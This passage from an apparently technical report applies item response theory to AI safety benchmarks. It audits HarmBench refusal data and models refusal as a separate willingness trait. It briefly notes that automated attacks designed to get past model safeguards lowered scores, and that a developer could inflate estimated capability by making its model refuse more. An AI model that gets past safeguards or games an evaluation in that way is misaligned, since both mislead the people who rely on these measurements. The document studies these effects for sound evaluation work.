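Stewart and colleagues ran several of these tests on HarmBench, where a model passes by refusing. They wanted to know whether the benchmark's score measures a single tendency to decline harmful requests, which they call *harmful refusal*. If it does, one latent trait should account for the pattern of passes and failures, and no item should show DIF between models from different developers.

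### The data

The responses come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers that averages the scores on five datasets. One dataset tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. The other four could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but on three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest) the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves too little variation to tell whether the items measure one trait or several. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

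A saturated dataset can still rank models, but the ranking is fragile. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a 2PL model to 1,000 items from AnthropicRedTeam. Models that scored 95.7% (43 failures) and 99.9% (one failure) could differ by nearly five units of θ. Because the top model failed only one item, its position depends heavily on a single response.

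HarmBench has a large influence on the overall HELM Safety score because models score near the maximum on the other benchmarks it includes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists overall scores of 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.84 for Grok-4. Their HarmBench scores were 0.98 and 0.40, and that difference accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in overall scores.

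The leaderboard listed 87 models, and Stewart and colleagues dropped six with incomplete data. They kept 398 of the 400 HarmBench items, which fall into three types:

| Type | Items | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 199 | A direct request for something harmful |
| Contextual | 99 | A harmful request within a longer scenario |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |

Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rated each reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark, so a reply with one minor lapse counts as a failure, just as a full set of harmful instructions does. They acknowledge that this rule discards information and that the judges' biases affect the results. Both judges are among the 81 models tested, so each graded its own replies.

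HELM's developers had few alternatives because other candidate graders often refused the task. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully graded only 72.8% of one model's HarmBench replies.

HELM also sends the requests unmodified, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wraps them in attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one kind of automated attack, the scores of nine models fell by 25.9% on average. The audit therefore measures how models respond to plain requests.

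### One trait or several

To compare IRT models with different numbers of traits, Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each IRT model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure was *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the IRT model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. If a model passes an item, predicting a 90% chance of a pass gives a loss of 0.11 and predicting a 10% chance gives 2.30, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

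The three-trait version has separate traits for standard, contextual and copyright items. The seven-trait version has one trait for each of HarmBench's subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation. The traits can correlate in both versions.

| Log-loss on hidden responses | 1PL | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.330 | 0.470 | 0.322 |
| Three traits, by request type | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.261 |
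| Seven traits, by subject | | 0.255 | |

Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits to seven because the three-trait model predicts almost as well with 1,039 estimated parameters instead of 1,363. They also fitted 2PL models with two to ten traits in which any item could depend on any trait. These all scored between 0.282 and 0.287, so adding traits beyond the second made almost no difference. They conclude that one trait is too few but don't claim to know the right number.

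The value of 0.470 stands out. The 1PL is a 2PL in which every item has the same discrimination, so a properly fitted 2PL must fit its training data at least as well as the 1PL does. Yet the AIC values that Stewart and colleagues report, which combine the fit to the training data with a penalty for extra parameters, imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the 1PL. The fitting procedure must have missed the best 2PL solution by a wide margin. Bad luck probably isn't the cause, because the researchers kept the best fit from 20 starting points in each split and the five results were nearly identical.

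With many items and few models, a 2PL is hard to fit. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination has no limit. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a fitting method that uses priors, which pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values.

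Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help on HarmBench. They split their AI models into two random halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and looked at the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept 38% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 76% with them. They also tested for equal discrimination and rejected it on all eight of their safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. The items therefore seem to differ in discrimination, which makes it even less plausible that a 1PL is the better description.

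Stewart and colleagues noticed that the 1PL had done better. They argue that the case for several traits doesn't depend on the 2PL, because using three traits also reduces the 1PL's log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263. Their main comparison uses the 3PL, the best of the one-trait models, and the three-trait 2PL beat it in all five splits.

This is good evidence that one trait is not enough, but the effect is much smaller than the 2PL results suggested. Three traits improve on the faulty 2PL by 0.212 and on the 3PL by 0.064, so more than two-thirds of the apparent gain over the 2PL is probably estimation error. The remaining gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%.

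One trait predicts most responses well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page reports a one-trait 1PL fit to the same release of HELM Safety. Given a random held-out pass and a random held-out failure, the fitted model assigns the pass a higher probability 92% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models on 17 random HarmBench items, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on all 400. They also say that safety may not be a single trait, but these results suggest that any additional traits matter much less than the main one.

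### The copyright items

Much of the separation between traits comes from the copyright items. In the three-trait model, the standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates at only 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual trait. The pattern is similar in the seven-trait model, where correlations are often between 0.65 and 0.85 among the other subjects and between 0.34 and 0.64 for copyright.

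Stewart and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 16 benchmarks, also found that the copyright items had much less to do with safety than the rest of HarmBench.

Stewart and colleagues therefore removed the copyright items and compared a one-trait 2PL with a version with separate traits for standard and contextual requests. Log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two. Two traits did better in all five splits, but the improvement was only 0.015, or about one percentage point in the typical probability given to the observed outcome. The 0.064 gain on the full dataset is more than four times as large, although the two figures come from different items and different one-trait models.

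The one-trait 2PL evidently fits much better here than on the full dataset. But Stewart and colleagues compared only 2PL models in this rerun, so there is no 1PL result that could reveal a smaller fitting problem. They say the rerun gives evidence of some remaining structure in the responses but does not establish that standard and contextual requests measure two distinct things.

A small gain could also come from near-copies in the pool, such as DeepSeek R1 with and without its reasoning hidden. Because the researchers hid individual responses instead of whole models, a near-copy's answers often remained in the training data. An extra trait could then improve the predictions by capturing which models are related, even if it wouldn't help predict a new model's responses. Hiding all the models from one developer at a time would be a harder test.

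Stewart and colleagues also examined the correlations between items without fitting an IRT model. They compared the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which indicate how much variation each successive dimension accounts for, with those of random data with the same pass rates. They expected only one eigenvalue to exceed the random cutoff, but several did. This is weak evidence of more than one trait, because pass-fail data can have several large eigenvalues even with a single trait if the items vary in difficulty.

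Traits are also hard to interpret when the model lets any item depend on any trait. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two-trait fits of this kind for 15 small benchmarks. In 14 of them, separate runs of the fitting procedure gave very different estimates of at least one parameter. Such fits can still predict well, since different sets of traits can give the same predictions. The three-trait model avoids most of this problem because the researchers assigned each item to a trait in advance.

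### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models

For the DIF analysis, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only two developers with at least eight models. The two groups had similar average pass rates, at 86.6% and 88.9%. The main test was Mantel-Haenszel, with models grouped into three bands by estimated refusal ability, and the team used logistic regression as a check.

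The researchers set the strict cutoff for a flag using 5,000 simulated matrices without DIF. If the simulation is realistic and no item has DIF, the chance of any flag is 5%. A looser cutoff, set separately for each item, allows about one false flag per 20 items.

| Models matched on | Strict cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel | Strict cutoff, logistic | Looser cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel | Expected by chance at the looser cutoff |
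|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all items | 13 | 17 | 94 | 20 |
| Score on the same request type | 1 | 2 | 50 | 20 |

Matching on the same request type removes nearly all the strict flags. It removes only about half of the looser ones, and the remaining 50 are two and a half times as many as chance would produce. The developers' models therefore probably still differ on some items, though few of the differences are large enough to identify individually.

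When the researchers matched models within each subject instead, cybercrime kept two Mantel-Haenszel flags and four logistic flags. Misinformation kept one logistic flag, and the other five subjects had none.

Stewart and colleagues favour the explanation that flags dropped because combining different behaviours in one score had made the items look unfair. But narrower matching can also hide a real difference between developers. Suppose, in an invented example without copyright items, that one company's models pass 80% of the standard items and 60% of the contextual ones, while another's pass 70% and 80%. Both average about 219 passes out of 298. Matching on the total reveals a gap of 20 points on contextual items and 10 points the other way on standard items. Matching on the contextual score compares models that are equally cautious in that setting, so the 20-point gap disappears even though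 the companies' models behave differently.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not rule out genuine differences between developers in particular areas.

The number of flags is also uncertain because the test has little data. On an average item, about three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model failed, so one different response can change the odds ratio considerably. The models are also not independent. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice among the 11 Anthropic entries, with and without extended thinking, and three of the OpenAI entries are versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stewart and colleagues say this clustering may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

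The poor 2PL fit could also affect the DIF results. The researchers describe the one-trait 2PL as their baseline for the single score. If they also used it for the DIF analysis, the ability estimates used for matching and the simulated data used to set the cutoff both came from a poorly fitting model. Repeating the analysis with the 1PL or 3PL would show whether the 13 flags remain.

Given these problems, the DIF results add little to the evidence that the items measure more than one trait. They do show how much the choice of matching score affects which items are flagged.

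### What carries over to other benchmarks

On a benchmark where refusing is the right answer, a general difference in caution is impact. Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones, whose average pass rates were 77.6% and 50.7%. Despite this gap, no item met the strict cutoff for DIF under any of the matching scores. The open-weight models were less likely to refuse overall, and this difference was consistent across items.

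A buyer can use the HarmBench score as a rough guide to how readily a model refuses plain harmful requests. For a more specific purpose, such as avoiding a model that will write malware, the cybercrime items are more relevant than the total. The copyright items are best reported separately, since they partly measure how much copyrighted text the model has memorized.

The audit can't show how refusals affect a capability test, because its response matrix records whether the judges considered a reply harmless, not whether the model could have carried out the request. Narrower matching could even hide refusal DIF on a capability test, because a score on virology alone, for example, would include the items that a classifier had blocked.

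Flags will not necessarily disappear on other benchmarks as they did here. Zheng and Yang adjusted for many more dimensions on five capability benchmarks and still found differences between model families on individual items. When they estimated these differences separately in two sets of models with no owners in common, the median correlations between the estimates were between 0.31 and 0.59. They also had far more data than Stewart and colleagues, with at least 1,823 models per benchmark.

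The newest models in the HarmBench audit date from November 2025, so it does not cover Claude Fable 5 or its classifiers. It includes two IBM Granite models, each with and without Guardian, IBM's separate safety model. Comparing the two versions of each would isolate the effect of a safety filter better than comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, but two pairs are too few for a DIF test.

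## Modelling refusal as a separate latent dimension

A DIF test or person-fit statistic can show that refusals have distorted a response matrix, but neither gives a corrected estimate of capability. An evaluator can get one by fitting a model with two latent traits, capability θ and willingness η. Several such models exist, differing mainly in how the two traits combine to produce a pass.

### A tree with two steps

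An IRTree splits each response into successive steps and gives each step its own curve. *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) uses the example of a ten-item test with missing answers. Testers usually count a missing answer as wrong or treat it as missing at random, but De Boeck and Partchev point out that both choices rest on untested assumptions. Their tree keeps the missing answer as a third outcome.

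On a benchmark, the first step is whether the AI model answers and the second is whether the answer is correct. For model *i* and item *j*, the chances are

w<sub>ij</sub> = σ(η<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>) for answering,

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)) for being correct, given an answer.

The new parameter s<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the item provokes refusals. A model whose willingness equals s<sub>j</sub> answers it half the time. To fit the tree, the analyst recodes each response into two pseudo-items, one per step.

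| Outcome | Chance | First pseudo-item | Second pseudo-item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1 − w | 0 | blank |
| Answered wrongly | w(1 − p) | 1 | 0 |
| Answered correctly | wp | 1 | 1 |

The last probability, wp, comes from the gate model, with w modelled by a curve. Model B refused items 2 and 3 of the six-item benchmark and passed the rest. Its row is therefore 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the first step, which records whether it answered, and 1, blank, blank, 1, 1, 1 for the second, which records whether its answers were correct. An abstention on an answerable item is coded as answered and wrong, because it is evidence about capability.

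The likelihood of the whole matrix is

L = ∏<sub>all</sub> w<sub>ij</sub><sup>d<sub>ij</sub></sup>(1 − w<sub>ij</sub>)<sup>1 − d<sub>ij</sub></sup> × ∏<sub>answered</sub> p<sub>ij</sub><sup>u<sub>ij</sub></sup>(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)<sup>1 − u<sub>ij</sub></sup>,

where d<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the model answered and u<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the answer was correct. Willingness appears only in the first product and capability only in the second.

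Software for multidimensional IRT can fit the tree if the analyst enters the blanks as missing data, as the tutorial *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* does in R. De Boeck and Partchev used more general regression software, which cannot estimate discriminations, so the analyst has to fix every a<sub>j</sub> in advance. With only a few dozen AI models, that restriction may help, because the tree already has at least two parameters per item.

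A high η describes how a model tends to respond and, unlike a high θ, does not indicate greater proficiency. In *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019) fitted item response trees to the decisions of fingerprint examiners, who answered "inconclusive" in 4,907 of 17,121 comparisons. They interpret the resulting traits as tendencies toward particular decisions, not as proficiency.

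### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 50 ordinary items and 50 on a sensitive subject, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Model D is able but often refuses, and model E is less able but answers everything.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, ordinary items | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Model D, sensitive items | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Model E, ordinary items | 24 | 26 | 0 |
| Model E, sensitive items | 24 | 26 | 0 |

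Both models pass 48 of the 100 items. If refusals count as failures, the 2PL estimate of θ is −0.08 for each, the value at which the chance of a pass is 0.48.

Re-estimating the item parameters would not solve the problem. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* notes, under a 2PL the AI model with the higher θ has the higher predicted chance of passing every item. But model D passes more ordinary items than model E (80% against 48%) and fewer sensitive ones (16% against 48%), and a single θ per model cannot reproduce both differences.

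The tree estimates model D's capability from its 60 answers. Model D got 48 of them right, or 80%, so θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, with a standard error of 0.32. Model E's estimate stays at −0.08, with a standard error of 0.20. The gap of 1.47 is nearly four times its standard error.

The willingness estimates here assume that s = 0 on the sensitive items and that ordinary items never draw a refusal. Model D answered 10 of the 50 sensitive items, so η = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Model E answered all 50, and a higher η always fits that result better, so the estimate has no upper limit. Adding a normal prior on η with mean 0 gives an estimate of 2.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 3.9 if it is 2. An evaluator can conclude that model E is very willing, but the exact estimate depends largely on the prior.

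The tree also predicts that model D would pass about 80 items if it answered all 100. The worst-case bounds for the same data are 48 and 88. The tree gives a single figure because it assumes that model D would do as well on the refused items as on the others, after adjusting for difficulty.

### Letting capability and willingness correlate

Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed a model with one trait for ability and another for the tendency to respond. They tested it in simulations and on data from a medical disability scale. Analysts usually assume that the two traits follow a joint normal distribution and estimate their correlation ρ from the data.

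This model is essentially the same as the IRTree. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018) write in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* that Holman and Glas gave four equivalent forms of their model, and that the IRTree is mathematically equivalent to the simplest. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applies a similar structure to language models, using the length of a model's written reasoning instead of its refusals.

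Refusals affect the estimate of capability, θ, only through the correlation ρ between willingness and capability. If ρ is zero, the estimate depends only on the answered items, exactly as if the analyst had left the refusals blank. The tree then adds an estimate of willingness but does not change the ranking on capability.

Suppose instead that the stronger models in a pool have stricter safeguards, so that ρ = −0.5, and that a new model's refusals put it at η = −2. Its expected θ is then −0.5 × (−2) = 1 before the analyst scores any of its answers.

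| Evidence from the answered items | Final θ if ρ = 0 | Final θ if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5, standard error 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| θ = 0.5, standard error 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When the model has answered few items, its refusals count for more than its answers in estimating its capability. This may improve estimates for a pool as a whole. *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* (Glas and Pimentel, 2006) found in simulations that ignoring this kind of missing data significantly increased estimation errors and that modelling it largely solved the problem. But on a leaderboard, a developer could raise its model's estimated capability by making it refuse more.

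Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, similarly objects to using such models to compare countries. He argues that a rule for missing answers is unfair if countries can manipulate it, and that this matters more than model fit. Setting ρ to zero when computing each AI model's θ is therefore safer for ranking, even if the analyst estimates ρ to study the pool.

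### When a refusal depends on the hidden answer

The tree and the Holman–Glas model both assume *latent ignorability*, which means that, given a model's θ and η and the item's parameters, a refusal carries no further information about whether the answer would have been right. Robitzsch simulated 1,500 students taking 20 items to see what happens when this assumption fails. The table shows the error in the estimated average ability, in standard deviations, when 10% of answers are missing.

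| Which answers go missing | Counted as wrong | Left blank | Holman–Glas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the tendency to respond | −0.139 | +0.037 | about 0 |
| Only answers that would have been wrong | about 0 | +0.159 | +0.149 |

Modelling the tendency to respond helps greatly in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Robitzsch prefers the Mislevy–Wu model, which has an extra parameter δ for the effect of the hidden answer. In the notation used here, the chance of answering becomes

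w<sub>ij</sub> = σ(η<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> − δu<sub>ij</sub>),

where u<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the answer is or would have been correct. With δ = 0 this is the Holman–Glas model. A strongly negative δ means that correct answers almost never go missing, so counting the missing ones as wrong is right.

Robitzsch also analysed mathematics results for 45 countries from PISA 2018, an international test of school students. In most countries, counting missing answers as wrong fitted the data better than the Holman–Glas model. Whether an answer was missing depended much more strongly on the hidden answer when students had to write their own answer than on multiple-choice items.

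The relationship between ability and responding can also vary within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) models the chance of responding as depending on both ability and a separate tendency to respond. In its application, ability significantly affected responding on a set of mostly mathematical items, but only weakly affected it on the logic and verbal items.

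These results come from students, who mostly skip questions they can't do, and refusals by AI models may not follow the same pattern. Epifantsev and colleagues tested two small models, which were about as accurate on the WMDP questions they refused in open-ended form as on those they never refused. This is consistent with a δ near zero. A classifier that reacts to correct, detailed answers about dangerous subjects would produce a positive δ. Robitzsch simulated only δ values from −10 to 0, so his results don't show how well the Mislevy–Wu model works for such a classifier.

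The benchmark data also cannot show δ directly, because they do not include the answers that models would have given to the items they refused. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the curves and the distribution of the traits, and usually on the assumption that all items share a single δ. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong even when the statistical model fits the data well.

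### Adding the traits together

Additive MIRT uses only passes and failures, so it requires no refusal codes. It models the probability of a pass as σ(a<sub>1</sub>θ + a<sub>2</sub>η + d). The analyst decides which items depend on η. In the example, ordinary items would have a<sub>2</sub> = 0 and sensitive items a<sub>2</sub> = 1, with a<sub>1</sub> = 1 and d = 0 for all items.

This also separates the two models. Model D scores 80% on ordinary items, so θ = 1.39. It scores 16% on sensitive items, which is a log-odds of −1.66, so η = −1.66 − 1.39 = −3.0. Model E has θ = −0.08 and η = 0.

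η then represents anything that lowers scores on the sensitive items, not only refusal. Suppose model F answers every question and has the same ability as model D in the ordinary subjects, but gets only 8 of the 50 sensitive items right because it never learned the subject. Its passes and failures could match model D's exactly, so the additive model would give it the same η of −3.0. In the tree, model F has high willingness, and its wrong answers appear in the second step.

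The additive model also lets high capability make up for low willingness, which is implausible for a hard block. The tree model avoids this by multiplying the probabilities of the two steps, which is why *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters* calls IRTrees *non-compensatory*. The additive model is mainly useful for old benchmarks for which only pass-fail scores remain.

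### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Greater willingness to answer can't lower a model's score on a test that rewards correct answers, but on other tests a model can fail by being too willing or not willing enough. Suppose a nurse asks about a poison, and the model passes only if it explains the treatment without explaining how to make the poison. A model that refuses outright fails, and so does one that explains everything.

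Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a curve for such items, which they call the 2x2PL. Each item has a lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit b<sub>u</sub>, and the model tends to pass if its tendency, again written θ, lies between them:

P(pass) = A × σ(a′(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) × σ(a′(b<sub>u</sub> − θ)).

If h is half the distance between the limits, then a′ = a + e<sup>1/h</sup> − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′h)<sup>2</sup>. These adjustments make the chance of a pass exactly 1 at the midpoint and roughly one half at each limit, even when the interval is narrow. For limits of −1 and 1 and a = 1, the chance is 1.00 at θ = 0, 0.57 at θ = ±1 and 0.07 at θ = ±2. As b<sub>u</sub> goes to infinity, the curve becomes the ordinary 2PL, in which a stronger tendency never lowers the chance of a pass.

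Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of answering questions one knows too little about. For each tendency, they made about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that capability would not limit the results. They had GPT-4.1 set the two limits of every question from a written rubric. They then gave twelve language models system prompts that pushed the tendency to one of seven levels, from −3 to +3.

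The correlation between the estimated θ and the prompt was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Introversion was the exception, with only 4 of 12 models reaching 0.9.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of the abilities each question demands, with and without ratings of the tendencies it demands. On six existing benchmarks, they measured how often the classifier ranked a random success above a random failure. Adding the tendency ratings improved this figure by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on new questions from benchmarks it had seen. The gain is small, and it is not direct evidence that a model's estimated θ carries over from one test to another, because the classifier used ratings of the questions.

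*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 8,376 generated items covering 28 tendencies. A second language model rated the items without seeing the limits of their intended intervals. It matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level on 83.2%. Every intended interval runs to one end of the scale, so no item is designed to detect both too much and too little of a tendency. None of the 28 tendencies is willingness to answer dangerous questions, though ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge) is close to the opposite of abstention.

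The 2x2PL has no term for capability, so on a hard benchmark the analyst would have to combine it with a capability curve. It also uses only passes and failures. In the poison example, models at θ = −2 and θ = 2 both pass 7% of the time, so the analyst needs other items or the refusal codes to tell which one refuses too much.

### What the data must contain

Estimating two traits requires more varied data than estimating one, including responses from some AI models that refuse some items and answer others. The analyst also has to fix the scale of each trait separately.

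As refusals become rarer, the responses give less information about η, and its standard error grows. The figures below show how quickly it grows for one model and 100 items that are equally likely to provoke a refusal.

| Refusal rate | Standard error of η |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 |

At a refusal rate of 1%, the uncertainty about one model's willingness is as large as the typical difference between models, so the estimate will depend heavily on the prior. The biomedical tests by Okonkwo and colleagues have this problem in an extreme form, because Fable 5 was the only model that refused often. A willingness trait fitted to those results would mostly separate Fable 5 from the other models, and four models are too few to estimate a meaningful correlation.

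One way to get a usable fit is to drop test-takers who rarely skip. In *A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped*, Johansson, Savi and Hofman (2024) fitted a two-step tree to data from an arithmetic game in which children skipped about 6% of problems. To identify the model, they included only children with at least 20 skips. This and their other criteria left 4,110 children. Children who skipped more also made more errors. The results therefore describe habitual skippers. On a benchmark, the same rule would remove models that always answer, which evaluators often want for comparison.

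If a classifier blocks all 50 sensitive items for model D, a lower η always fits better, just as a higher one did for model E, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues got an estimate like this when they prompted OpenAI's o1 to be extremely cautious about answering. The fit gave θ = −13.68 with an uncertainty of 393.09, on a scale where the prompts ran from −3 to +3. When every item in the block is refused, reporting that the model answered none of the 50 items is more informative than reporting its η.

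We could still estimate model D's capability, because it got 40 of the 50 ordinary items right, but θ would then describe its capability in the ordinary subjects. Suppose that, across AI models, capability in the sensitive subject correlates at 0.8 with capability in the ordinary ones and has the same average and spread. Even if model D's θ of 1.39 were exact, its pass rate on the sensitive items could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 91%. A tree with one capability trait hides this uncertainty because it fixes the correlation at 1.

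Comparing groups of models requires separate anchor items for each trait. Ordinary questions that no model refuses are the natural candidates for capability anchors. Willingness anchors must provoke refusals equally in every group, and may be hard to find. If one developer's classifier covers biology and another's covers cybersecurity, neither subject provides fair anchors, and a single willingness trait probably doesn't describe both groups.

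An estimate of η applies only to the items, prompt and harness that produced it, because refusal rates can change with the question format. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested eight models on questions about preferences in several formats. The models refused 8.6% of questions in the format that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes, and the paper concludes that a refusal rate from one format is weak evidence about the rate in another.

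The second step also has missing data, because the log never shows whether a model would have answered a refused item correctly. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, explains that in a model with successive steps, the parameters of a later step apply only to responses that got past the earlier ones. The estimated difficulty of a virology item therefore applies only to the models that answered it. To check whether it also holds for the models that refused, an evaluator needs outside data, such as results from a different prompt or from a version of the model without the classifier.

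### Refusals that track what a model knows

One kind of rerun directly measures whether declining is related to knowledge. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies *knowledge-aware refusal*, which counts as abstention in this report. A model that is good at it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right.

The *Refusal Index* is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. Estimating it takes two passes. The first lets the model decline, and the second repeats the declined questions with a prompt that requires an answer. A statistical model then estimates the underlying correlation from the four resulting counts.

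In this invented example, two models each decline 40 of 100 questions and would get 55 right if they answered everything.

| | Declined, would be wrong | Declined, would be right | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines mostly what it doesn't know | 30 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 0.69 |
| Declines by topic | 18 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 0 |

The first model scores 75% on the questions it answers, and the second scores 55%. Leaving out the declined questions therefore greatly overstates the first model's capability but gives the right figure for the second.

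The tree's assumption fails if declining still predicts errors among questions of equal difficulty, so an evaluator would need to check for this within bands of difficulty. A high Refusal Index alone is not enough to show that the assumption fails, because a model may decline mainly hard questions, and the tree already accounts for difficulty.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. To test whether the index depends on how often a model refuses, they prompted five models to be more or less cautious on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The average relative change in the index was 0.07, but increases and decreases partly cancelled out. Ignoring signs, the average was 0.18, compared with 0.54 for a common score that combines accuracy and attempts. Model family predicted the index better than model size did.

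The second pass works because a model that is only unsure will usually guess when told to answer. But requiring an answer does not remove a safety classifier, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse again. The Refusal Index is therefore easier to measure for abstentions than for policy refusals.

Abstention also needs a different tree. Kreitchmann and colleagues reverse the order of the steps, so that a test-taker first either knows the answer or doesn't, and only those who don't know decide whether to guess or leave the item blank. Capability then directly affects the chance of a blank. In their simulations, estimates of the tendency to leave blanks were worse for more capable test-takers, who rarely have to decide whether to guess.

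A benchmark that draws both refusals and abstentions would need a tree with three steps: whether a policy stops the model, whether the model knows the answer, and whether it guesses if it does not. The log must then record the two kinds of non-answer separately. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that an image lacks the information to answer, codes refusals based on missing evidence separately. It also flags replies that both refuse and attempt an answer, which would fit neither branch of a tree. Few benchmarks have enough distinct models to estimate three steps well, so it may be more practical to count abstentions as wrong and keep the two-step tree.

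### A two-stage study of political answers

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted a model of refusal and then a separate model of the remaining answers. They wrote 105 statements about US social and economic policy and collected open-ended responses from six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and four copies of these that the researchers had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative. Another language model classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

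| Model | Share of responses coded "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| ChatGPT, liberal | 0.42% |
| ChatGPT, conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama | 55.02% |
| Llama, liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama, conservative | 12.56% |

The first stage uses a 2PL to model the chance that a language model avoids each statement. The second uses a model for ordered categories to place the remaining answers on a left-right scale. Wachter and colleagues report that the stages explain 86% and 90% of the variation, respectively, and that off-the-shelf language models fall between their liberal and conservative versions. They conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking a side and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

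Allowing a model not to answer improves on tests that force it to choose a level of agreement, but the rest of the design has several weaknesses. Both stages use the symbol θ, and the first θ is described as a score for ideological bias even though it measures avoidance. The results section says that the second stage fits "another θ". The study fits these two traits separately instead of in a joint model, so it does not estimate how avoidance and political leaning are related.

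The effective sample is also much smaller than 630 respondents. Each model answered every statement 105 times, and the researchers counted each run as a separate respondent to satisfy a rule of thumb of five respondents per item. But repeated runs of one model mostly reproduce the same response patterns. If every statement had the avoidance rates in the table, the 630 runs would carry about as much information on avoidance as 10 independent respondents. The main contrast is between the standard models and their fine-tuned copies, so the avoidance trait may largely reflect which models the researchers had fine-tuned.

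Both printed formulas give the probability as e<sup>x</sup>/(1 − e<sup>x</sup>), but the denominator should be 1 + e<sup>x</sup>. At x = 1 the printed version gives −1.58, which cannot be a probability. The researchers fitted their models with standard software, so this is probably a misprint that did not affect the estimates. The second formula also conditions on the response being in at least a given category, which is a feature of sequential models in Tutz's classification. The researchers name the generalized partial credit model, which instead compares two neighbouring categories.

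The conclusion about bias is too strong for the data. ChatGPT answered about 8 of the 105 statements in an average run, so its estimated leaning is based on a small and probably unrepresentative selection. Its high avoidance rate means that it seldom took a side under these prompts, so the data don't show which side it would have taken on the rest. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study and plan further tests of its robustness.

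## How many dimensions safety and capability benchmarks contain

An analyst who fits separate traits for capability and willingness assumes that two dimensions are enough. Analysts can check this assumption in several ways, which often give different results.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

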